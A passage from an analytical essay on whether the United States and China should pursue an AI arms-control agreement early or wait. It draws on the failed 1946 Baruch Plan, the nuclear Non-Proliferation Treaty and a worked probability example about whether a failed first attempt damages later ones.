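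More cases would help show how often such attempts succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe name the efforts to put aviation under international control between 1920 and 1945 as the next best comparison. Governments did not create an international air monopoly either, but a second failure is weak evidence about the success rate if researchers chose both cases because they were ambitious and unusual. Researchers would also have to count quieter attempts, including those that succeeded so thoroughly that few people now remember the danger.

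### The case for acting early

The argument for acting early is that governments will consider ambitious proposals only for a short time. Hatz finds this idea in several studies of the nuclear precedent. Officials soon build careers and budgets around winning a race. By the time Baruch spoke, both governments had programmes to protect and public positions to defend.

Some people already think time is running out for an AI agreement. In November the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said, according to VOA, that it "can't wait until 2027". 玉渊谭天 was more hopeful, describing the policy window as open, with both governments willing and only the method undecided.

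Hatz describes a related argument by Toby Ord, who studied the early years of nuclear research. Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project, so Ord expects the main ideas behind powerful AI to leak as well, and rival teams to catch up soon after. A developer who planned to leave safety research until just before building such a system would have very little time to do it. Ord was writing about research rather than treaties, but negotiators who put off their technical preparation would have the same problem.

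Learning only from disasters is also harmful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that fatal AI mistakes would happen repeatedly until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. He wanted people to work out beforehand how such errors might start or prolong a war.

### The case for waiting

Boudreaux and colleagues, who traced the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability, think an agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a benefit in collective restraint. A narrow agreement that both sides want may achieve more than an ambitious one that neither will enforce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

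Waiting also gives engineers time to find out which safeguards work. If governments had signed the Baruch Plan in 1946, they would have relied partly on denaturing, which turned out to give little protection with plutonium. An AI treaty written in a hurry might have a similar flaw, such as a limit on computing power that better algorithms soon made useless.

Trust may also take time. Hatz reports that Ding compared cases in which the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. This is a reason to start modest exchanges now, even if one expects a treaty to take decades.

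The nuclear precedent is weak because the conditions for agreement were so dangerous to create. The superpowers became vulnerable to each other by building thousands of weapons, and they came close to using them over Cuba in 1962. With AI, waiting might not lead to balance at all, because one country could first gain a decisive lead or lose control of a system. Chan also suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks. If so, a closer race could make Washington less willing to talk at first, even if it later made both governments more willing to accept limits.

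### Does a failed attempt spoil the next one?

The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because a government that tries early and fails can usually try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt now has a 10 per cent chance of success. Better conditions would raise this to 30 per cent later, but there is an even chance that by then it is too late for any agreement. A government that waits has a 15 per cent chance. One that tries now and again later has

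0.10 + (0.90 × 0.15) = 0.235, or 23.5 per cent.

But if an early failure left enough bitterness to cut the later chance from 15 to 5 per cent, trying twice would give only a 14.5 per cent chance of success, slightly worse than waiting. So whether an early attempt improves the overall odds depends largely on how much damage a failure would do.

A failed attempt to set up a warning channel or exchange testing methods would probably do little damage, and neither measure requires mutual vulnerability or inspectors in secret sites, so there is little to gain by waiting. Publicly demanding strict limits on training is riskier. If one government did so before it had any idea how to check compliance, and the other refused, both might spend years defending positions they had taken for an audience.

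The record after 1946 gives some support to this worry. The Soviet government still made new offers in 1947 and 1948, but the majority on the UNAEC measured them against the plan it had already approved and found them inadequate. The offers may well have been inadequate, but delegates who had not yet committed themselves in public would have had more freedom to ask Gromyko what inspectors would be allowed to see under his proposals.
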